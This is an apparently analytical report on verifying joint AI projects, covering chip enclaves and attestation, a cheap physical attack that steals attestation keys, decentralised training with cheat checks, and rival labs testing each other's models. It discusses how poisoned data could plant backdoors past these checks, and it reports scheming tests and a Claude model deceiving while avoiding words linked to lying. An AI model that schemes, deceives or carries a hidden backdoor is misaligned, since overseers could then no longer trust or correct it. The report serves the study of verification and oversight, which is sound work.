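| Does that software contain a mistake or a hidden function? | No, somebody has to read it |
| Are the training examples harmless? | No |
| Could the finished model reveal the records? | No |
| Will the host keep the machine running? | No |

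Gu and colleagues note that even firmware with a valid signature may contain security flaws. A flaw doesn't change the hash, so the check would pass even while an attacker was exploiting the flaw. Nvidia also doesn't promise to prevent denial of service, because a chip can't stop the host from unplugging it.

Poisoned examples are as well hidden in an enclave as they are under MPC, but searching for them is much more practical. The data owner and the developer could agree on an AI filter and run it on the hidden records at almost normal speed, whereas MPC might take months. The enclave's signed statement would show that the agreed filter ran, but not that it caught every poisoned example.

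### Tying weights to agreed data

A developer could show its partners one set of training data and secretly train on another. Repeating the training wouldn't necessarily expose this, because the same code and data can produce different weights each time. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, July 2024) presented a way to link a model to its training data. The system, AICert, was a joint project of the non-profit Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up that works on enclaves.

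AICert used a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the motherboards of most servers. The chip recorded hashes of the machine's software as it started, then of the training instructions and data, and finally of the finished weights. It signed them together:

certificate = Sign(Hash(software), Hash(instructions), Hash(data), Hash(weights))

If somebody adds 250 poisoned documents to the training data after the partners have approved it, the hash in the certificate will not match the hash of the approved data. But if the documents were added before the approval, the certificate will still be valid.

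Aguirre and Millet overstate what such a certificate can show when they suggest that a verifier could use it to confirm that training introduced no backdoors. They acknowledge elsewhere that the project did not deal with poisoned models or data. AICert also worked only for fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. Its developers planned to add GPUs with confidential computing.

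A joint project could still use the idea by issuing a certificate for each stage of training. The weights from one stage would have to match the weights that went into the next, so an undeclared stage would cause a mismatch. The certificate could also include the hash of random starting numbers that the partners generated together, so that the host couldn't rig them. Unlike a mathematical proof of correct training, a signature from a chip takes almost no computing.

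### Why some programs slow down more than others

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They ran the same programs on the same machine, with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protections on and then off.

| Work | Slowdown with protections on |
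|---|---|
| Answering questions, four GPUs, well-tuned software | 1.5% |
| Answering questions, eight GPUs, well-tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering questions, one GPU, standard software | 35% to 39% |
| Training a model with 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The GPUs calculate just as fast with the protections on, but communication takes longer. Because instructions must be encrypted, handing one small job to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection, up from 3.5 without it. In a test that handed over about 181 such jobs per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection as without. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the jobs into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Standard software bundles fewer jobs and waits for results more often, which explains most of the gap between 3% and 39%.

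Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs must exchange results at every layer of the network, and the protections encrypt everything they exchange. Better software can't remove that work. Using 8-bit numbers makes the calculations faster, so the encrypted exchanges take up a larger share of the time.

Transfers between the processor and the GPU were also an important source of delay on older hardware, according to an earlier study of the H100's generation cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Still, a joint project could easily tolerate a slowdown of 13% or even 24%, which is far smaller than the slowdown from MPC.

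### From eight chips to thousands

All of these figures are for a single machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, gave a limit of eight GPUs for one confidential virtual machine as of August 2025. A protected run that used EFAI's whole allowance, about 11,400 chips, would take this many separate virtual machines:

11,400 / 8 = 1,425

The largest models would not fit in one group of eight B200s, which has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, and training it needs several times more.

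A large run therefore has to pass data between machines constantly. Normally each GPU sends its data straight to the network, often at around 50 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid report that the protections block this route. The data has to go through the processors at both ends instead, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU.

They did not measure the effect on training across machines, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that two machines each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and swap their adjustments after every step. At two bytes per weight, that is 82 gigabytes, or about 10 for each of the eight GPUs:

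10 / 10 = 1 second, compared with 10 / 50 = 0.2 seconds

Each training step took about 16 seconds, so an extra second or so would be tolerable. The delay would be much worse for a model so large that its layers had to be split between machines, because those machines would exchange data many times within each step.

A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly. Asad and Grunseid say it depends on hardware and drivers that were not yet available for their system. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the biggest frontier models. Post-training a model that fits on one machine is a much more realistic use.

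### A key stolen with cheap equipment

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine could extract secret attestation keys from Intel server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team obtained the keys by observing the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but the team spent less than $1,000, using parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand.

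With a stolen key, the attackers could sign false statements that seemed to come from a fully up-to-date Intel machine. Nvidia's system relies on the processor next to the GPU, so they could also present a genuine statement from a GPU in a different computer as their own, without breaking into Nvidia's chip. They then passed Nvidia's checks while running AI programs with no protection.

The research affected nearly every kind of server enclave on sale:

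- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6.
- On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.
- Nvidia's confidential computing was affected through the processors it depends on.

Two similar attacks earlier that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

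Intel replied that it still considers such physical attacks outside what its products promise to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that the company plans no mitigations. A software update would not be enough, because the weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. That design let Intel raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the design on existing processors.

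Nvidia's promises are less clear. Two months before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed a goal of protecting against "basic physical attacks", such as devices that monitor a server's memory traffic, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". The attack seems basic, since its device costs less than $1,000, but Intel or AMD is responsible for protecting the processor's memory.

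Excluding physical attacks makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators and trusts the cloud company to guard its building. In a joint project, the host owns the building and may be the partner the others fear most. A host with one stolen key could make unprotected machines look protected until the chip maker found out and revoked the key. The host could then copy the records and old weights that the data owner and developer sent to those machines. It could also alter the training and sign a certificate for the agreed version. One stolen key would therefore be enough for both extraction and covert steering, which usually need different attacks.

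Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. This is good advice if an outside company runs the machines, but it helps little if one of the partners hosts them, unless the other partners can station their own people there.

### The companies and government behind the keys

Even if the host is completely honest, the partners still have to trust Nvidia, which puts the keys in the GPUs, signs the firmware, publishes the list of approved hashes and decides which certificates to revoke. Nvidia also offers to run the whole check as an online service, for which it collects each GPU's internet address and unique identity. It could therefore learn a fair amount about when and where a secret project was running. Intel runs a separate checking service, but Nvidia's service still verifies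 the GPU.

All three makers are American. If the US government forced Nvidia to sign altered firmware and add its hash to the approved list, a foreign partner's check would still pass. The partners could freeze the list, but they would then miss security fixes. They also couldn't tell what the firmware already on it did. Gu and colleagues found that outsiders could read only one component of the system, the driver that links the operating system to the GPU.

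Nvidia could also lock the partners out by revoking their GPUs' certificates. A government that used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models might well consider asking Nvidia to do this. Using Chinese chips would only reverse the problem, since American partners would then have to trust a Chinese company and its government.

Could the partners examine the chips themselves? Harack and colleagues say that nobody knows how to map all the transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart doesn't clear the next. Random sampling helps only if a cheat needs to rig many chips. Suppose that inspectors destroy 100 of 10,000 chips and can recognise a rigged one when they see it. If 500 are rigged, the chance of finding at least one is about:

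1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If only one chip is rigged, the chance is 1%. Even one rigged chip inside a protected group could leak the data that the other chips send it.

### Cages, cameras and neutral ground

Since chipmakers don't promise to stop physical attacks, the partners could try to keep the host from physically accessing the machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls for enclosing the hardware in cases or rooms that prevent tampering, or at least detect and record it. Harack and colleagues warn that this is very difficult against a state willing to spend a lot of time and money on getting in. Cameras and other sensors can monitor the machines, but they may also record secrets or have weaknesses of their own.

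Another safeguard is to send each machine a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. If the host switches a machine off to open it, the answers stop. This fails if the host has already copied the machine's key, because another machine could then answer, so the partners would want inspectors present from the day the machines arrive. Inspectors could identify a chip simply by covering part of it with glitter glue and photographing the pattern, which is hard to reproduce.

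At the workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. The organisers thought several layers of defence could make it harder for an attacker to stay hidden. They doubted that signed statements from chips would be enough on their own against a state that controlled the data centre. Sensors outside the machines could help by measuring their power use. These measurements give only a rough picture of what the machines are doing, but they don't depend on any key and they reveal less about the partners' secrets.

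Harack and colleagues also propose a neutral data centre that the partners build, maintain and guard together. The main computers could stay with the host and produce commitments to the code, data and weights. The host would later submit the real files to the neutral centre, where programs would check that the files matched the commitments and followed the agreed rules, without showing them to anyone. A small centre for checks would be easier to protect than the whole training site, but someone would still have to choose which country to put it in. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for building one needs more research.

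The commitments could come from confidential computing or from new devices on the network cables. Like one of the nuclear information barriers, these devices could use older, simpler chips, which both sides can inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but say many questions about their cost and difficulty remain open. Using both methods would be safer than either alone, because a stolen Intel key would not let the host falsify the record from the cables.

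Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a similar check next to each AI chip. A small processor would monitor what goes into and out of the AI chip and allow only work that follows rules the partners have agreed on. A tamper-resistant case would enclose both. The partners could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. The main advantage is that the partners would have to trust only the small processor and the case, whose designs could be public, and not the AI chip, which nobody can fully inspect.

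These safeguards are at different stages of development. Anyone can already rent GPUs with confidential computing. The workshop's organisers thought it was practical to prove which version of a model is running using current methods, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that links a model's answers to its weights. Neutral data centres, flexHEG and enclosures that could withstand attacks by a state are still mostly research or designs. In May 2026, RAND and two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, were still hiring to build prototypes of verification systems.

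## Training across computers with many owners

A joint project could avoid depending on one host by spreading the training over machines owned by different partners. Start-ups already train language models this way over the internet, on strangers' computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community runs from runs in which one company links several of its own data centres, as companies have done for several frontier models. Like a company's run, a project between states would use a few large sites, but the sites' owners might cheat, as in a community run.

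### Strangers write the answers

In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how they took QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it by reinforcement learning on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. More than 800 machines contributed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Each round of training worked roughly like this:

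1. Prime Intellect's own training cluster sent the current weights, a file of 62 gigabytes, to the outside machines. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. The outside machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems.
3. Automatic tests marked each answer right or wrong.
4. Validators that Prime Intellect trusted checked a random sample of the submitted work.
5. The training cluster adjusted the weights to make the right answers more likely.

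The outside machines kept working while new weights were in transit, so their answers came from a version of the model about two rounds old. These machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster.

Training raised INTELLECT-2's score on a 2024 mathematics competition slightly, from 76.6% to 78.8%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 83.4% to 81.5%. On the 2025 edition of the competition it scored 64.9%, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 89%. Most of INTELLECT-2's ability came from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had trained on its own.

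A participant could try to earn its reward with less work, and Jaghouar and colleagues had a check for each of the obvious ways.

| Way to cheat | Check |
|---|---|
| Use a smaller or compressed model | Compare the model's internal values with those of the correct model |
| Stop answers early | Accept an ending only at the maximum length, or where the model gave it a probability above 10% |
| Pick easy problems | Calculate each machine's problems from its address, the round and its number of submissions |
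| Report impossible scores | Reject values outside a fixed range |

For the first check, the outside machine records a short code, calculated from the model's internal values, every 32 tokens. A validator then feeds the finished answer into the correct model and compares the values. Checking an answer this way can be up to 100 times faster than writing it, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Prime Intellect penalised machines whose submissions failed and removed them from the pool.

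All this protected Prime Intellect from the participants, but they had no similar protection from Prime Intellect, whose cluster made every change to the weights. In a joint project, the partner running that cluster would still be a powerful host, even if most of the computing took place elsewhere.

### Seventy strangers and one model

In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues went further by having outsiders do the pre-training itself. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave at any time, and at least 70 participants contributed. Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, coordinated them. Each round used contributions from at most 20 participants, and 17 on average.

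The main obstacle to training over the internet is the amount of data the machines have to exchange. In ordinary training, they combine their changes to the weights after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years.

Covenant-72B's participants each started a round with the same weights and took 30 training steps alone, which lasted 20 minutes. They then calculated how far each weight had moved. The software sorted these changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 for its position. Normally each change takes 32 bits, so the saving was:

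(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Since the participants also communicated only once every 30 steps, the total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. They kept the changes they had not sent and added most of their value to the next round's changes, so that a small but steady change would eventually be sent. All participants then downloaded the selected contributions and applied their average to the weights. This left the chips idle for only 70 seconds per round.

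The finished model was about as good as two older models that single organisations had trained in ordinary data centres.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| Finishing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

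Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text, so this is a good result for the method. But Llama 2 was released in July 2023 and was far behind the frontier by March 2026.

### Scoring a contribution

With open participation, somebody has to decide which contributions to use. Covenant-72B relied on a validator running a program called Gauntlet. It applied a participant's changes to the model and measured how well the model then predicted a small sample of text:

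score = prediction error before the change − prediction error after it

Gauntlet gave useful contributions a positive score. It also gave each participant its own portion of the training text and compared how much the participant's changes improved the model on that text and on other text. If the changes helped more with the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work or ignored its own portion, and it received a negative score. Gauntlet rescaled the contributions so that nobody could take over the model by sending enormous changes.

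These scores are good for detecting laziness and mistakes but much less likely to reveal a backdoor. A participant could train properly on its portion of the text and add a few poisoned documents, and its changes would still make the model better at predicting ordinary text. The 250-document study suggests that a small number of poisoned documents might be enough. The partners would also have to agree on who ran the validator, since the operator could favour some contributions and exclude others.

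### How far behind the frontier

A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B this gives:

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. The planned European laboratory, EFAI, could supply as much computation in little more than a day. Covenant-72B also used little data, even for an open model. Marin 535B-A23B, which did not depend on strangers' machines, finished pre-training in November 2026 on 18 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as Covenant-72B. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains its design.

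The network has announced a much larger training run, for a model with a trillion parameters. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported the plan in April 2026, and also reported that the company behind Covenant-72B had left. The successor project has published a 10-billion-parameter model, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up about five and a half years after the end of 2025. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. It thinks the communication problem is solvable.

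Epoch AI cites research in which splitting a training run among eight separate groups of machines had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. It estimates that 10,000 groups might need six times as much computing as a single data centre. These figures are encouraging for states that already own large data centres, because three partners with one large site each would be near the low end of that range.

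The same methods would make a ban on large training runs harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could secretly do a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

### Models that nobody holds whole

Every participant in training INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B received a complete copy of the weights. This did no harm, because the developers published the weights anyway. In a closed project that worked the same way, each partner would receive the finished model.

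An alternative is to split the model by layers. One participant's machine runs the first few layers and passes the results to the next, so each participant needs only its own part. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports an early training run of a 100-billion-parameter model, larger than Covenant-72B, split into 16 such parts. It ran over the internet at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

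The company Pluralis has trained several smaller split models. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, one with 8 billion parameters had trained on 532 billion tokens by May 2026, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 62 billion that September. A dashboard showed that Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Splitting a model into parts doesn't by itself prevent theft from an open network. A participant could keep leaving and rejoining under new names, receiving different parts until it had them all. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by repeatedly changing the parts so that old ones don't work with new ones.

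Suppose that a tiny model has two parts. The first multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The participants now double the first number and halve the second, to get 12 and 2.5. The model still multiplies by 30. But a thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15, which is wrong. In a real model the participants do this with large random tables of numbers instead of a 2, and then delete the tables:

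*V* → *VT* and *U* → *T*⁻¹*U*

Here *V* holds the last weights of one part, *U* holds the first weights of the next, and *T* is the random table. Multiplying *T* by its inverse *T*⁻¹ cancels it out.

Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to two models with up to about a billion parameters, and the models still worked almost as well as before. Changing the parts every 30 seconds slowed the use of a model by about 3% and training by 1.6%. A model assembled from parts taken at different times performed no better than an untrained one, and repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch.

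That protection is good but weaker than originally proposed. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) defined an unextractable model as one that would take at least as much computing to extract as to train a new one. Long and colleagues also ran all their experiments on single machines that simulated a network.

Their method depends on having a crowd of participants. They estimate a thief's chance of collecting a complete, matching set as:

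(*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)ˢ

In this formula, *T* is the number of times the parts have changed, *p* is the thief's share of the machines, *R* is the number of copies of each part, and *S* is the number of parts. If the thief has 0.1% of the machines and there are 16 parts with ten copies each, the chance after 100 days of changes every 30 seconds is only about 10⁻¹⁹. But the formula assumes that *p* is very small. If three partners each own a third of the machines, 3*pR* is at least 1, and the formula gives no guarantee.

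Three partners could instead each keep the same parts of the model throughout training, so that none of them ever received the others' parts. Two partners who colluded would still have most of the model, and any partner allowed to query the finished model could still distill it.

Long and colleagues acknowledge another serious drawback in that nobody can inspect the weights or disable them to switch the model off. Partners who feared that the model had a hidden loyalty would have to look for it by questioning the model, and auditors limited to that kind of access have often failed. The partners could reassemble the model to inspect it, but the site where they did so would then hold a complete copy.

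### Doing some of the work again

Scoring a contribution shows whether it helped, but not whether the participant trained as agreed. To find that out, another partner can repeat part of the training. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments use this method to check each other's large training runs. In a joint project it would work roughly like this:

1. The host saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, dividing the run into segments. It gives the other partners a hash of each copy, so that it can't change the copies later.
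2. It also records the code, data and random numbers for each segment.
3. After the host has handed over the hashes, the other partners choose some segments at random.
4. They load the copy from the start of each chosen segment, repeat the training, and compare the result with the next copy.

Suppose that a run has 10,000 segments, that 1% of them are false, and that the partners repeat 300. The chance that all 300 are honest is about 0.99³⁰⁰, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

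1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This takes only 3% as much computing as the original run. If just one segment is false, however, the chance of finding it is:

300 / 10,000 = 3%

A 3% chance of being caught would probably not deter a government that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. To raise that chance to 95%, the partners would have to repeat 9,500 segments.

A cheat may need to falsify only one segment. Each segment contains 0.01% of the training text, about 60 times the 0.00016% that was enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model in the 250-document study. Later training might weaken a backdoor planted all at once, but a cheat could choose one of the last segments.

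Repeating the work also can't detect poison in the agreed data. If the data owner added 250 poisoned documents to its records before the run, and the host trained on them as agreed, every segment would pass the check.

Whoever repeats a segment needs the weights, the data and the code in readable form. Scher and Thiergart therefore say that the work should take place in a data centre that all sides trust, which they call "a tall order". The neutral centre that Harack and colleagues propose might be suitable. Repeating 3% of a run that used EFAI's whole allowance would take about 340 chips running for a year. For a model with a trillion weights, the partners would also need about 20,000 terabytes of storage for the 10,000 saved copies.

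### When honest chips disagree

Two honest partners can run the same segment and get slightly different weights, because computers round as they calculate and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a chip that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

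AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. They add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the timing. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences can grow. The partners therefore can't check a training run just by comparing hashes.

The partners could accept any result that is close enough. Prime Intellect's check on answers does this with codes that stay similar when the model's internal values are similar. It works across different chips and still detects a compressed model. But it applies only to generating answers, where errors have less chance to build up. In training, a wide margin would let a cheat push the weights slightly in a chosen direction at every step.

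The other approach is to make the results identical. The partners could use the same chips and force them to add in a fixed order, which usually makes training slower. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh found a way to get identical results on different chips. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded any number close to the boundary between two rounded values. The checker rounds those numbers the same way. The researchers reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters.

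### Proofs instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof of training would make the trusted data centre unnecessary. The host would commit to the data and the starting weights, train the model, and produce a mathematical proof that running the agreed procedure on them produced the finished weights. The other partners could check the proof without seeing the data or weights. The proof would cover every step rather than a random sample, so a single false segment would make it fail. Unlike an attested training record, it would not depend on a secret key inside a chip.

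Proving that training was done correctly is difficult because it takes so much computing. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested a proof system called Kaizen on an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, however long the training had lasted, so the partner doing the training has to do nearly all the extra computing.

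If the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, one equally small step for a model the size of Covenant-72B would take:

7,200 × 15 minutes = 75 days

Training Covenant-72B took more than 100,000 steps, each with far more data. The comparison is crude, since language models and image networks work differently and more computers could share the job. But it suggests that proofs would have to take many thousands of times less computation before partners could use them for a frontier model. They may become practical sooner for small adapters or for selected steps of a larger run.

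## Labs and governments testing each other's models

Partners who cannot verify a training run can still test the resulting model. Rivals can also test each other's models without building one together, and some have begun to do so. This testing does not require the developer to share its weights or the tester to reveal how it built its own models.

The two sides have much more to hide in some tests than in others. Governments testing a model that anyone can download have almost nothing to protect, while two competing companies each have a valuable model to protect. The hardest case is testing a secret model with secret questions, because whoever runs the test would normally see both.

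### Ten governments and a public model

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). China was not a member.

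By July 2025 the network had completed three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a trial run on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

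The third exercise was about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Its subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the same nine participants for this exercise as for the second. Neither list includes the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

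The International Network of AI Safety Institutes mainly wanted to compare testing methods. It reports that in the first exercise, members recorded exactly how they had tested the model so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well the tools worked together.

Two honest testers can get different scores from the same model for many reasons. They may word the instructions differently, allow more or less randomness in the answers, or grade the answers with different software. When testing agents, one tester may allow ten attempts at a task and another fifty. When tests are run in several languages, translation can make a harmful request sound milder than the original.

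Chance also plays a part. Suppose that two institutes each draw 100 questions at random from the same large collection, and that the model would get 80% of the whole collection right. The typical error in each institute's score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

One institute could easily report a score of 76% and the other 84% without either having made a mistake. Friendly governments can meet and resolve the difference. But a developer whose model was tested by a rival could dismiss any bad score as a product of the tester's methods, so the two sides would need to agree on the methods before anyone saw a result.

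The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It now concentrates on the science of testing. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of language models.

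### What governments hold back

Sharing methods for testing a public model is much easier than sharing what an institute has learned about a secret one. Adan and colleagues expected institutes to withhold details of how a model is built, as well as their best techniques for drawing out its abilities, because a rival could use both to build stronger AI. They also warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew it would pass the results to other governments. They suggested sharing the most sensitive methods only among countries that already share intelligence.

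A developer's own government can also try to delay foreign testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official justified the request partly by saying "they're American companies". The US government reversed the request within weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

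Britain is one of the United States' closest allies and had been testing American models before their release. If its access can depend on a request from the White House, a rival state could hardly rely on getting any. A joint testing agreement between states would have to specify when testers get access to each model and whether a government may delay that access.

### OpenAI and Anthropic swap tests

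In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API, which customers' software uses to send questions to a model, and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interrupted the tests.

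| OpenAI's test | How it worked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password | Users tried to trick the model into revealing a password from its hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Refusing harmful requests | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, mostly because of marking errors |
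| Getting facts right | Questions about people and other facts, with no web search | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered far more but made more errors |
| Scheming (breaking rules or deceiving people to reach a goal) | 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

In one scheming scenario, the model could get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The model then faced a situation where breaking the promise would produce a much better result.

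Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarises Anthropic's findings. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic also tested behaviour that OpenAI did not usually prioritise, such as whistleblowing, and OpenAI valued these scenarios. This is a good argument for letting a competitor test a model, because the competitor's staff have different blind spots.

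### Can a competitor mark fairly?

OpenAI warned that the scores weren't strictly comparable. It had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for situations where its own smaller models misbehaved. Another test replayed conversations that human testers had devised to trick particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on it, but might have failed a test designed around its own weaknesses.

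The automatic marking was also unreliable. Asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against tenants, Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 instead listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the marker scored this as a failure. OpenAI found such errors by reading many of the answers itself and reported that they were more common for the Claude models, but a less scrupulous competitor could have published only the scores.

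A tester that marks every answer correctly can still favour one model through its choice of what to count. Suppose two models each get half of their attempted answers right. One refuses 70 of 100 questions, so it gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The other refuses 10 and gives 45 of each. The first model does better if the tester counts wrong answers, and the second does better if it counts right ones. OpenAI reported both sides of this tradeoff, and on one of its two factual tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

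The exchange required each company to reveal very little. An API gives no access to weights or training data, and neither company tested the other's unreleased models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the exchange left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning, but found Opus 4's harder to interpret than o3's because Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even while deceiving someone.

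This access is enough to find many kinds of bad behaviour but, as Anthropic's own auditing game suggests, probably not a well-hidden loyalty.

Shortly after the exchange, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that the team had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the exchange. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The companies could apparently distinguish safety testing from commercial use, although both uses involve sending the model questions and reading its answers.

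### The agreement they dropped

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* broke the story that September. The agreement would have been legally binding, according to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to retain the other's data from the tests.

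OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's models but abandoned it for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests that distillation and legal liability were obstacles.

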